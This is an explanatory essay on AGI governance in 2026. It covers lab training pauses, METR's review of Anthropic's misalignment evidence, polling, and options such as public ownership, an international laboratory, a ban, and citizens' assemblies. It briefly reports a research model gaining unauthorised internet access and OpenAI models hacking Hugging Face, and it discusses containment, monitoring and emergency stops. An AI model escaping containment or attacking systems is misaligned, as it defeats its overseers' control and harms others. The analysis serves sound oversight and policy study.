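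OpenAI stopped some of its work twice. In August it announced a two-week pause in part of its training, Axios reported. It then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, because a research model had gained limited access to the internet. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published in November, describes what the company changed. It now trains frontier models without a live internet connection and uses its strongest models to look for weaknesses in the barriers. A central system can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. Staff must also pass a review before they move a model from research to internal use, and again before release.

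OpenAI has also begun to write safety cases. Hastings-Woodhouse proposed safety cases and an emergency stop for a national AGI project, and OpenAI has introduced both without becoming a national project. The main difference is that Hastings-Woodhouse wanted to give the final say to a board whose decisions Congress had made binding, whereas OpenAI's managers can change the company's rules. The managers restarted training after a pause of less than two weeks, and outsiders have to trust their judgement that this was long enough.

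Anthropic announced a longer delay on 30 November. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei said the company would delay its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic also stopped general releases of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model in research on making AI more capable.

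The company had gone public eleven days earlier, so it risked upsetting its new investors. The effect on safety may be very small, though. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two or three days, and Anthropic's smaller research projects continued in the meantime.

Even so, the delay weakens the claim that competition makes any pause impossible. If the United States is six months ahead of China, a six-week pause by every American laboratory would use up about a quarter of the lead. Anthropic accepted a pause of that length alone, even though its American competitors were much closer behind it than China was. It has not shown that it would accept the six-month pause that Aschenbrenner thought safety might require.

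### Dissent inside and criticism from outside

On 9 October OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on sensitive information, which it called a "breach of trust". It denied that the firings were about safety concerns or speaking out. The three reject that account and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety, according to the Associated Press. Korbak recalls being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. Korbak replied that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that OpenAI's statements about the dismissals had made other employees less willing to disagree about safety.

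Outsiders cannot settle the dispute without seeing the investigation. A company has to protect its secrets, especially if foreign spies want them, and safety staff can break a reasonable rule like anyone else. But outside evaluators depend heavily on what insiders tell them, and an employee who has watched three colleagues lose their jobs may tell them less. The researchers could at least give their side to reporters, which a scientist in a classified AGI project could not safely do.

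METR also published a review of Anthropic on 20 October. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of causing a catastrophe by pursuing unintended goals. METR's best guess was that this was true, but mainly because the models were not capable enough, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. It called the company's evidence "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". It was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, METR also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than it appeared from outside.

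This is a serious problem for the view that careful scientists can manage AGI by themselves. If the models are safe mainly because their abilities are limited, each improvement removes some of that protection, and Anthropic might not notice when too little protection remained. This also makes the six-week delay look sensible but short. In Anthropic's favour, it let a critic examine unpublished evidence, and the critic was able to report unflattering conclusions.

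The Pentagon's nearest equivalent to METR is the GAO, which found the empty posts in the Pentagon's oversight office. Congress can order the GAO to investigate and can require the department to answer. METR has no such authority behind it, so a company that disliked its conclusions could refuse to cooperate next time. But the GAO was checking whether an office had enough staff, which is much easier than checking whether a model has hidden goals. A military AGI project would need an inspector with the GAO's legal powers and METR's technical skill.

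### Who tightened the limits, and why

The main decisions of the year differ in who made them and what prompted them:

| Decision | Effect on limits | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|
| The Pentagon demands "any lawful use" | Looser for the military | The belief that speed wins wars |
| The Air Force suspends its order to drop Anthropic | Looser for contractors | Apparently the NSA's need for Mythos |
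| The Commerce Department makes Anthropic withdraw two models | Tighter for 19 days | Security concerns |
| The government reviews new models | Tighter for developers of closed models | Fear of cyberattacks and biological weapons |
| Six companies sign the safety accord | Slightly tighter | Public alarm and White House pressure |
| OpenAI pauses training in September | Tighter for less than two weeks | A failure of its own containment |
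| Anthropic delays its next model | Tighter for at least six weeks | No incident, according to Amodei |

The Pentagon wanted fewer limits on its own use of AI, while officials mostly wanted more limits on companies and foreigners. That fits the prediction that soldiers seek advantage over an enemy, but civilians made these decisions. The president appointed both Hegseth and Michael, a former Uber executive. Civilian control of the military worked as intended, in the sense that officers carried out the politicians' policy of going faster. It had a similar result when President Truman decided to build the hydrogen bomb.

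Two of the leading laboratories stopped briefly although no law required it, which contradicts the idea that scientists never stop. But outside pressure may have influenced them. OpenAI was dealing with a loss of public trust after its models hacked Hugging Face in July. The government had already forced Anthropic to withdraw two of its models, and in August officials told both companies that the government would review new models before release. Each company might have slowed down because it was worried about its model, or because it would rather choose its own pause than have Washington impose one. Amodei's explanation may be true, but nothing in the public record can confirm it.

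One year under one administration cannot establish how armed forces in general would treat AGI. Another defence secretary might have accepted Anthropic's two limits, as the department did until late 2025. The evidence is also skewed towards conflicts that became public. A lawsuit revealed the emails between Michael and Amodei, but the discussions that led seven other companies to sign agreements remain private. Some of those companies may have won concessions.

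The events of 2026 provide even less evidence about the phrase "whichever nation led". No Chinese court has published correspondence between the People's Liberation Army and DeepSeek, and no outside group has reviewed a Chinese company's safety claims as METR did Anthropic's. Some Chinese officials have privately discussed arms control for AI, and Evan Medeiros, a former White House official, thinks they are more interested in it than in nuclear talks. They might be concerned about the technology, or interested only because China is behind. American officials would learn more by making Chinese officials a specific offer than by drawing conclusions from Anthropic's treatment in Washington.

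## Other ways to decide who builds AGI

Officials and company executives made nearly all the important decisions about frontier AI in 2026. Opinion polls give a rough idea of what the American public would have chosen instead. Several writers and politicians have proposed other ways to decide who should build AGI, or whether anyone should.

### What the public wants

In an AP-NORC poll, 64 per cent of US adults thought AI was developing too fast, 27 per cent thought the pace was about right and 8 per cent thought it was too slow, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). About eight in ten thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and slightly under half said the same of competing with China.

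Other pollsters asked about particular policies. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers military use, and Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026) covers public ownership. Three polls asked about an AI pause. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) summarises one that Public First ran for Politico, and Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* reports another by Data for Progress. Bryson Gillette ran the third, *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI.

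| Poll | Who answered | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll, March 2026 | 1,397 adults | "Do you support or oppose the military using AI to select military targets?" | 36% support, 51% oppose |
| Verasight, June 2026 | 849 adults | A senator's plan to make AI companies transfer 50% of their stock to a publicly owned fund | 69% support |
| Public First, September 2026 | 2,064 adults | Whether to pause AI development to reduce risks, or continue | 48% pause, 31% continue, 22% don't know |
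| Data for Progress, September 2026 | Over 1,300 likely voters | A bill to pause advanced AI for a time and ban superintelligence | 68% support, 25% oppose |
| Bryson Gillette, autumn 2025 | 2,000 adults | An immediate pause on advanced AI until developers prove it safe | 64% support |

Support for a pause depends heavily on how the question is worded. Public First made people choose between a pause and the benefits of carrying on, whereas Data for Progress described a specific bill. Verasight didn't offer a "don't know" option, so some of the 69 per cent may have had no settled view. When Verasight told another 841 people that the senator was Bernie Sanders, 64 per cent supported his plan. Some people also gave contradictory answers. In Bryson Gillette's survey, 52 per cent of people who work in AI supported unrestricted development, and at least as many supported heavy regulation, so some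 must have supported both.

People agree much less about who should be in charge. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* reports a December 2025 poll of 1,001 registered voters, in which eight in ten preferred a careful approach. But 28 per cent wanted the technology industry to oversee AI, 26 per cent the states, 24 per cent Congress and 11 per cent the president. Only 5 per cent of adults told Quinnipiac that the people and organisations leading AI development represented their interests. In Verasight's survey, 49 per cent wanted the government to have the final say in disputes about safety, 15 per cent preferred the companies, and the rest were unsure.

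The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) also reports that people's first choice to make decisions about advanced AI was international scientific organisations, closely followed by national government agencies. This complicates the argument against leaving AGI to scientists and soldiers, because many people seem happy to let scientists decide as long as they don't work for AI companies.

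None of these results shows directly whether people want armed forces to build AGI. In Quinnipiac's poll, 56 per cent of Republicans and 20 per cent of Democrats favoured AI targeting. In Bryson Gillette's survey, 61 per cent thought military surveillance and automated weapons were a good reason not to develop AI that matches human experts. A military AGI project would probably start without broad public consent, although someone who opposes AI targeting might still want soldiers to guard a laboratory.

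CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports a September survey of 2,051 adults in which very few wanted to stop AI completely. Most wanted to slow it down, but most also thought the United States had to develop it faster than China. Digi24's *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global* reports that Public First asked the same questions in six Western countries, and that majorities in several of them would accept falling behind other countries if that made AI safer. People who want both to slow AI down and to stay ahead of China have good reason to prefer an arrangement that also binds China.

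### Four questions for each arrangement

Six alternatives to a military project differ in who decides, who builds, who can stop the work and how anyone would discover cheating.

| Arrangement | Who decides | Who builds | Who can stop it | How cheating would come to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private development under public rules | Companies, within legal limits | Companies | Regulators and courts, if the law lets them | Audits, incident reports, whistleblowers |
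| Civilian national programme | Congress and the president | Companies and universities, with public money | Congress, by ending the money | Public reports and hearings |
| Public ownership | The public owner | The existing laboratories | The owner | The owner's access to records |
| International project | Member states | A joint laboratory | A vote of the members | Inspectors looking for rival projects |
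| No AGI | Governments, by law and treaty | Nobody | Any government that enforces the ban | Chip tracking and inspections |
| Public deliberation | Citizens, through a legislature | Whoever the citizens allow | The legislature | One of the methods above |

### Private companies under public rules

American states have begun to regulate private development. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both require the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). California's law also protects whistleblowers. An Illinois law will require yearly independent audits from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

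Under the California and New York laws, companies still decide what to build. The laws mostly require disclosure, so a company could publish a weak plan, follow it and stay within the law. New York's law covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and its maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, about 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue for the smallest of them. In Verasight's survey, 81 per cent of respondents wanted the federal government to be able to block the release of a risky system, which would go much further than the state laws.

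On 30 November 2026 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed that developers agree on a limit to how far AI may exceed human intelligence. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), developers would raise the limit as safety methods and human abilities improved, and a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before it passed each limit. Altman and Brockman argue that people could lose control of even an AI with exactly the right goals if it became much too clever for them to understand.

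OpenAI would set the limits partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Suppose a model reads a passage of N words and tries to predict each one before seeing it. If it gave the first correct word a probability of p₁, the second p₂ and so on, its perplexity is

(p₁ × p₂ × … × pN)^(−1/N)

A model that gave every correct word a one-in-eight chance would have a perplexity of 8, while a better model that gave each a one-in-four chance would have a perplexity of 4. Developers would promise not to go below an agreed perplexity until they could monitor their models well enough. *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric* (2026) reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had suggested this a week earlier. He thinks AI could help produce fundamental advances in training methods as soon as 2027, and that these could outpace improvements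 in monitoring.

According to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*, Pachocki accepts that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and does not capture gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Two models with the same perplexity could therefore have very different abilities. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that the measure would be easy to game. Altman and Brockman also did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it.

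A law could fill those gaps. Dario Amodei wants public agencies or licensed testers to have the power to block a model's training or release. He also wants companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop its successor. Kommersant's *Politico* notes that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic might break American antitrust law if they agreed among themselves to slow down. A law might solve that problem too.

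The main danger is capture, where an industry gains control of its regulator. Few people outside the companies know how to test a frontier model, so a regulator would hire from the companies and lose staff to them. OpenAI also chose the main measure for the limits it proposed. In Verasight's survey, 43 per cent thought AI companies propose rules mainly to benefit themselves, and 9 per cent thought the rules were mainly meant to protect the public. A regulator with its own computers and well-paid testers would be harder to capture, but it would still have no authority over a laboratory in Beijing.

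### A civilian programme like Apollo

Chessen and Martell (2025), in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, propose a public, civilian-led effort modelled on the Apollo Moon programme. Matt Chessen is a former diplomat who works at RAND, and Craig Martell was the Pentagon's first chief digital and AI officer. They estimate that the Manhattan Project and Apollo each cost about 0.4 per cent of the American economy a year, a share that would be $100 billion today.

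Their programme would spread AI through schools and small businesses, develop uses such as personalised teaching and cyber defence, and pay for research that companies neglect. It would also fund safety and security research, collect data, expand the energy supply and conduct diplomacy with China. The government would provide money and coordination, while companies, universities and the states did much of the work.

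Chessen and Martell think a secret military project would destroy public trust. They point to nuclear power, which by their count caused only 11 deaths in the United States in 70 years but spread slowly because many people associated it with bombs and feared radiation. They also doubt that America would win a contest of giant construction projects, since China planned 150 new reactors between 2020 and 2035 and was adding generating capacity five times as fast as America. They expect the country that applies AI best to gain more than the country that invents it.

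Apollo's history offers some support. In January 1967 a fire killed three astronauts during a rehearsal on the launch pad. NASA flew no crew for the next 20 months while engineers redesigned the capsule and Congress held public hearings, and the United States still reached the Moon first. But NASA, a civilian agency, had not told Congress that the programme's director, an Air Force general named Samuel Phillips, had severely criticised the capsule's contractor in 1965. Congress learned of his criticism only after the fire.

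An open programme would leak. Chessen and Martell reply that knowledge of AI has already spread and that trying to contain it would probably fail, though they want to protect expensive models from theft. A more serious weakness is that the programme would not replace private development. If Congress ended the programme's funding, the companies would carry on. Chessen and Martell also want American dominance in AI, so the Chinese government might not believe the programme was peaceful.

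### Public ownership without military command

The journalist Ackerman (2026), in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, wants the state to seize the AI companies and pay their owners nothing. He compares AI to a weapon of mass destruction and sees control of it as a contest over sovereignty that the people have to win. He would use the Defense Production Act, but the act does not provide for taking over a company, and the Constitution requires the government to pay for property it takes. In 1952 the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing steel mills during the Korean War. Ackerman's plan would need at least a new law, and probably compensation.

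Bernie Sanders has proposed a milder version. A bill he presented in June 2026 would require the largest AI companies to make a one-time transfer of half their stock to a public fund. The fund, which Sanders values at about $7 trillion, could compensate people who lose their jobs to AI, according to Realtid's *Amerikaner stöttar förslag om att tvinga till sig AI-aktier*. Support for going further may be growing on the left. People's Policy Project's *Popularist Public Ownership* (2026) reports that far more Democratic voters favour public ownership and operation of AI than oppose it, though an advocate of the idea commissioned the poll.

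Critics of the fund, including some who want stricter regulation, point out that the state would have a financial reason to favour the companies. If millions of people depended on payments from the fund, a government that paused AI development would cut their income. One remedy is to give ownership and safety regulation to separate bodies. Congress did something similar in 1974, when it broke up the Atomic Energy Commission because the agency both promoted and regulated nuclear power.

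Public ownership could also concentrate power. Anthropic was able to refuse the Pentagon's terms and sue in 2026 because it was a private company. The head of a state laboratory who refused would be disobeying the president, who also commands the armed forces and could appoint someone more willing. Keeping a publicly owned laboratory out of military hands would therefore require a law limiting what the Pentagon could ask of it and a board the president could not dismiss at will.

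### An international project

States could build AGI together, so that no country had to fear another's success. The nearest precedent is the Baruch Plan of 1946, which drew on a proposal made that March by a committee that included J. Robert Oppenheimer. The committee proposed an international authority to control the world's uranium mines and run every plant that could make material for bombs. It thought inspection alone would fail, because inspectors would have to judge whether a country wanted its plant for electricity or for weapons. If no one but the authority could run such plants, any other plant would be proof of cheating.

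A joint AGI laboratory could use the same rule. If its members banned all other training runs above an agreed size, inspectors would not have to judge each run's purpose.

The financier Bernard Baruch presented a revised plan to the United Nations in June 1946, and it failed for several reasons:

- **The order of the steps.** The United States would keep its bombs until the controls worked, while the Soviet Union would have to open its mines and give up its own programme first. The Soviet Union proposed the reverse: destroy the bombs, then negotiate controls.
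- **Punishment.** Baruch insisted that no great power could veto penalties for cheating. The Soviet government expected the other members to outvote it.
- **Secrecy.** Inspectors would have travelled freely through a closed dictatorship.
- **Mistrust.** The United States tested two atomic bombs at Bikini Atoll in July, during the talks, and Stalin was already building his own.

In December, ten of the twelve countries on the UN's atomic energy commission voted for the plan, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and it could not work without them. Stalin might have rejected any plan that kept him from having a bomb. Still, anyone drafting an AGI treaty should worry about the first reason the plan failed. China is behind, as the Soviet Union was, and would probably refuse to freeze its work while the United States kept its lead. An American offer would be more convincing if it began with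 a sacrifice, such as pausing the largest American training runs during the talks.

A joint laboratory would also leak, because researchers from every member state would learn its methods and could take them home. CERN, the European physics laboratory, avoids this problem by publishing its results and doing no military work, but the methods for building AGI might be too dangerous to publish. If the laboratory built AGI, its managers would control a more powerful system than any government had. The member states would need a way to overrule the managers even after the system existed.

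Vaynman and Volpe's "AI cartel" would require less of its members. The leading states and companies would keep building separately but enforce common standards. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, founded after India's 1974 nuclear test, is somewhat similar. Its members restrict exports that could help other countries make bombs. An AI cartel could refuse chips or models to anyone who broke its rules, and the best chips would be hard to get elsewhere because few companies make them. China would have to be a member, or Chinese companies would supply the countries the cartel shut out. A cartel would also leave most of the world with no say.

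### Not building AGI

Another option is to ban AGI. In *Keep The Future Human*, Anthony Aguirre proposes to do this by limiting computing power to about 10²⁷ operations for training a model and about 10²⁰ operations a second for running one. Hardware in the chips could enforce these limits. Companies could still make powerful tools for particular jobs.

Computing power is easier to measure than intelligence, but the limit would have to keep falling as training methods improved. Kaplan wrote in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations. That is less than a tenth of Aguirre's training limit.

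A lower limit would be harder to police. Nvidia's H100, the standard AI chip of 2023, can do roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second during training. These are the approximate requirements for a training run that lasts 100 days:

| Operations | H100 chips needed | Electricity |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁷ | 290,000 | 400 megawatts |
| 10²⁶ | 29,000 | 40 megawatts |
| 10²⁵ | 2,900 | 4 megawatts |

A satellite could hardly miss the first of these. The last would fit in an ordinary commercial building.

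*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a September 2026 bill from Sanders and Casar, would ban capabilities instead. It would stop advanced AI development until a new federal agency had written rules, and ban superintelligence permanently. The agency would monitor frontier models and supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. Individuals who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face a "corporate death penalty". The bill would also make it US policy to seek similar bans abroad and use export controls in the meantime.

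The bill defines superintelligence as AI that can match or exceed human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or could easily be modified to do so. Most writers would call that AGI. The definition might cover models that companies already sell, since these prove major theorems and do most kinds of software work. The bill also covers any system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. That is closer to what people fear, but a developer would have to find out whether a model had this ability without letting it try.

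Barnett and Scher propose an international halt to frontier AI development. States would first build an "Off Switch", which consists of the laws, institutions and technical means to restrict dangerous AI everywhere. This would include finding the world's advanced chips, moving them into data centres that inspectors could monitor, and being able to shut them down. States could then stop frontier development until researchers knew how to continue safely. Even governments that had not decided on a halt would benefit from the Off Switch, because it would let them stop quickly after a serious accident.

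The obvious objection to a halt is that nobody could enforce it. Chips are small, many people know how to train models, and a government that believed AGI would let it dominate the world would have a strong reason to cheat. Tracking would work best for new chips, because only a few factories make the most advanced ones, but inspectors would also have to find millions of chips already sold. Those chips would wear out over a long halt, but researchers would also learn to do more with fewer of them unless the agreement restricted research. Restricting research would mean policing ideas, which democracies rightly dislike.

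A halt wouldn't need perfect enforcement to be useful. A secret project would have fewer chips and staff than an open one, and it couldn't recruit publicly or earn money from customers. If cheating were slow and expensive enough, other states would have time to detect it. But if an intelligence explosion needed only a few thousand chips, even one undetected project could be catastrophic.

### Asking the public first

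Lazar and Pascal ask in *AGI and Democracy* whether democracies should allow anyone to pursue AGI at all. They point out that leading developers expect to build it within a few years, so the people it would affect may lose their chance to influence the decision if they wait. Most of the other arrangements assume either that somebody will build AGI or that nobody should.

One way to decide who builds AGI is a citizens' assembly, in which people chosen by lottery hear evidence, discuss it and vote. Ireland used one to consider its ban on abortion. The 99-member assembly recommended changing the law, and 66 per cent of voters agreed in a 2018 referendum. California already has a state-run programme for public deliberation.

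Members of an assembly might reach different conclusions from poll respondents, because they would have time to learn. Bryson Gillette tested people's knowledge of what AI can do. Among high scorers, 79 per cent thought possible human extinction was a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, compared with 48 per cent of low scorers, which suggests that learning makes people more cautious. However, 46 per cent of people who rated their own knowledge as advanced or expert supported unrestricted development, so an assembly's decision might depend heavily on which experts it heard.

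A citizens' assembly followed by a referendum would also be slow. Ireland's assembly first met in October 2016, 19 months before the referendum. If an American assembly began in January 2027 and the process took as long, the vote would be in August 2028, by which time some forecasters expect AI to have overtaken the best human researchers. Congress could temporarily limit AI capabilities until the vote, although companies would lobby hard against it. An American vote would also bind only Americans. The Chinese government might not hold a vote, or might ignore the result.

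### Where armed forces would still be needed

Any laboratory that builds AGI will need protection from foreign spies and saboteurs, so the NSA and other military or intelligence agencies would have a role under a private system, an Apollo programme or public ownership. They could protect the laboratory without choosing what it builds.

An international laboratory raises a harder problem, because the army that guards it could also seize it. The American committee of 1946 suggested spreading uranium plants among several countries, so that no state could gain a decisive lead by seizing those on its territory. States could divide an AGI project similarly, by placing data centres in several countries and designing the system to run only if every member supplied its part of a digital key.

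A ban within one country needs inspectors, police and courts more than soldiers. Of all the options, an international halt might need armed forces the most, because someone would have to deal with any state that refused to join. Sanctions and a refusal to sell chips would come first. The next steps would be much like the sabotage and air strikes of MAIM, though a treaty would make it clearer what was forbidden. Force might stop a small country, but it couldn't realistically make the United States or China obey, so a halt would depend on both governments believing that AGI was too dangerous for either to build.

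Both would also have to let inspectors into military data centres. Armed forces usually demand exemptions for secret work, and each government would be tempted to grant one. But a treaty that exempted military computers would stop companies from building AGI while leaving each country's armed forces free to build it in secret.
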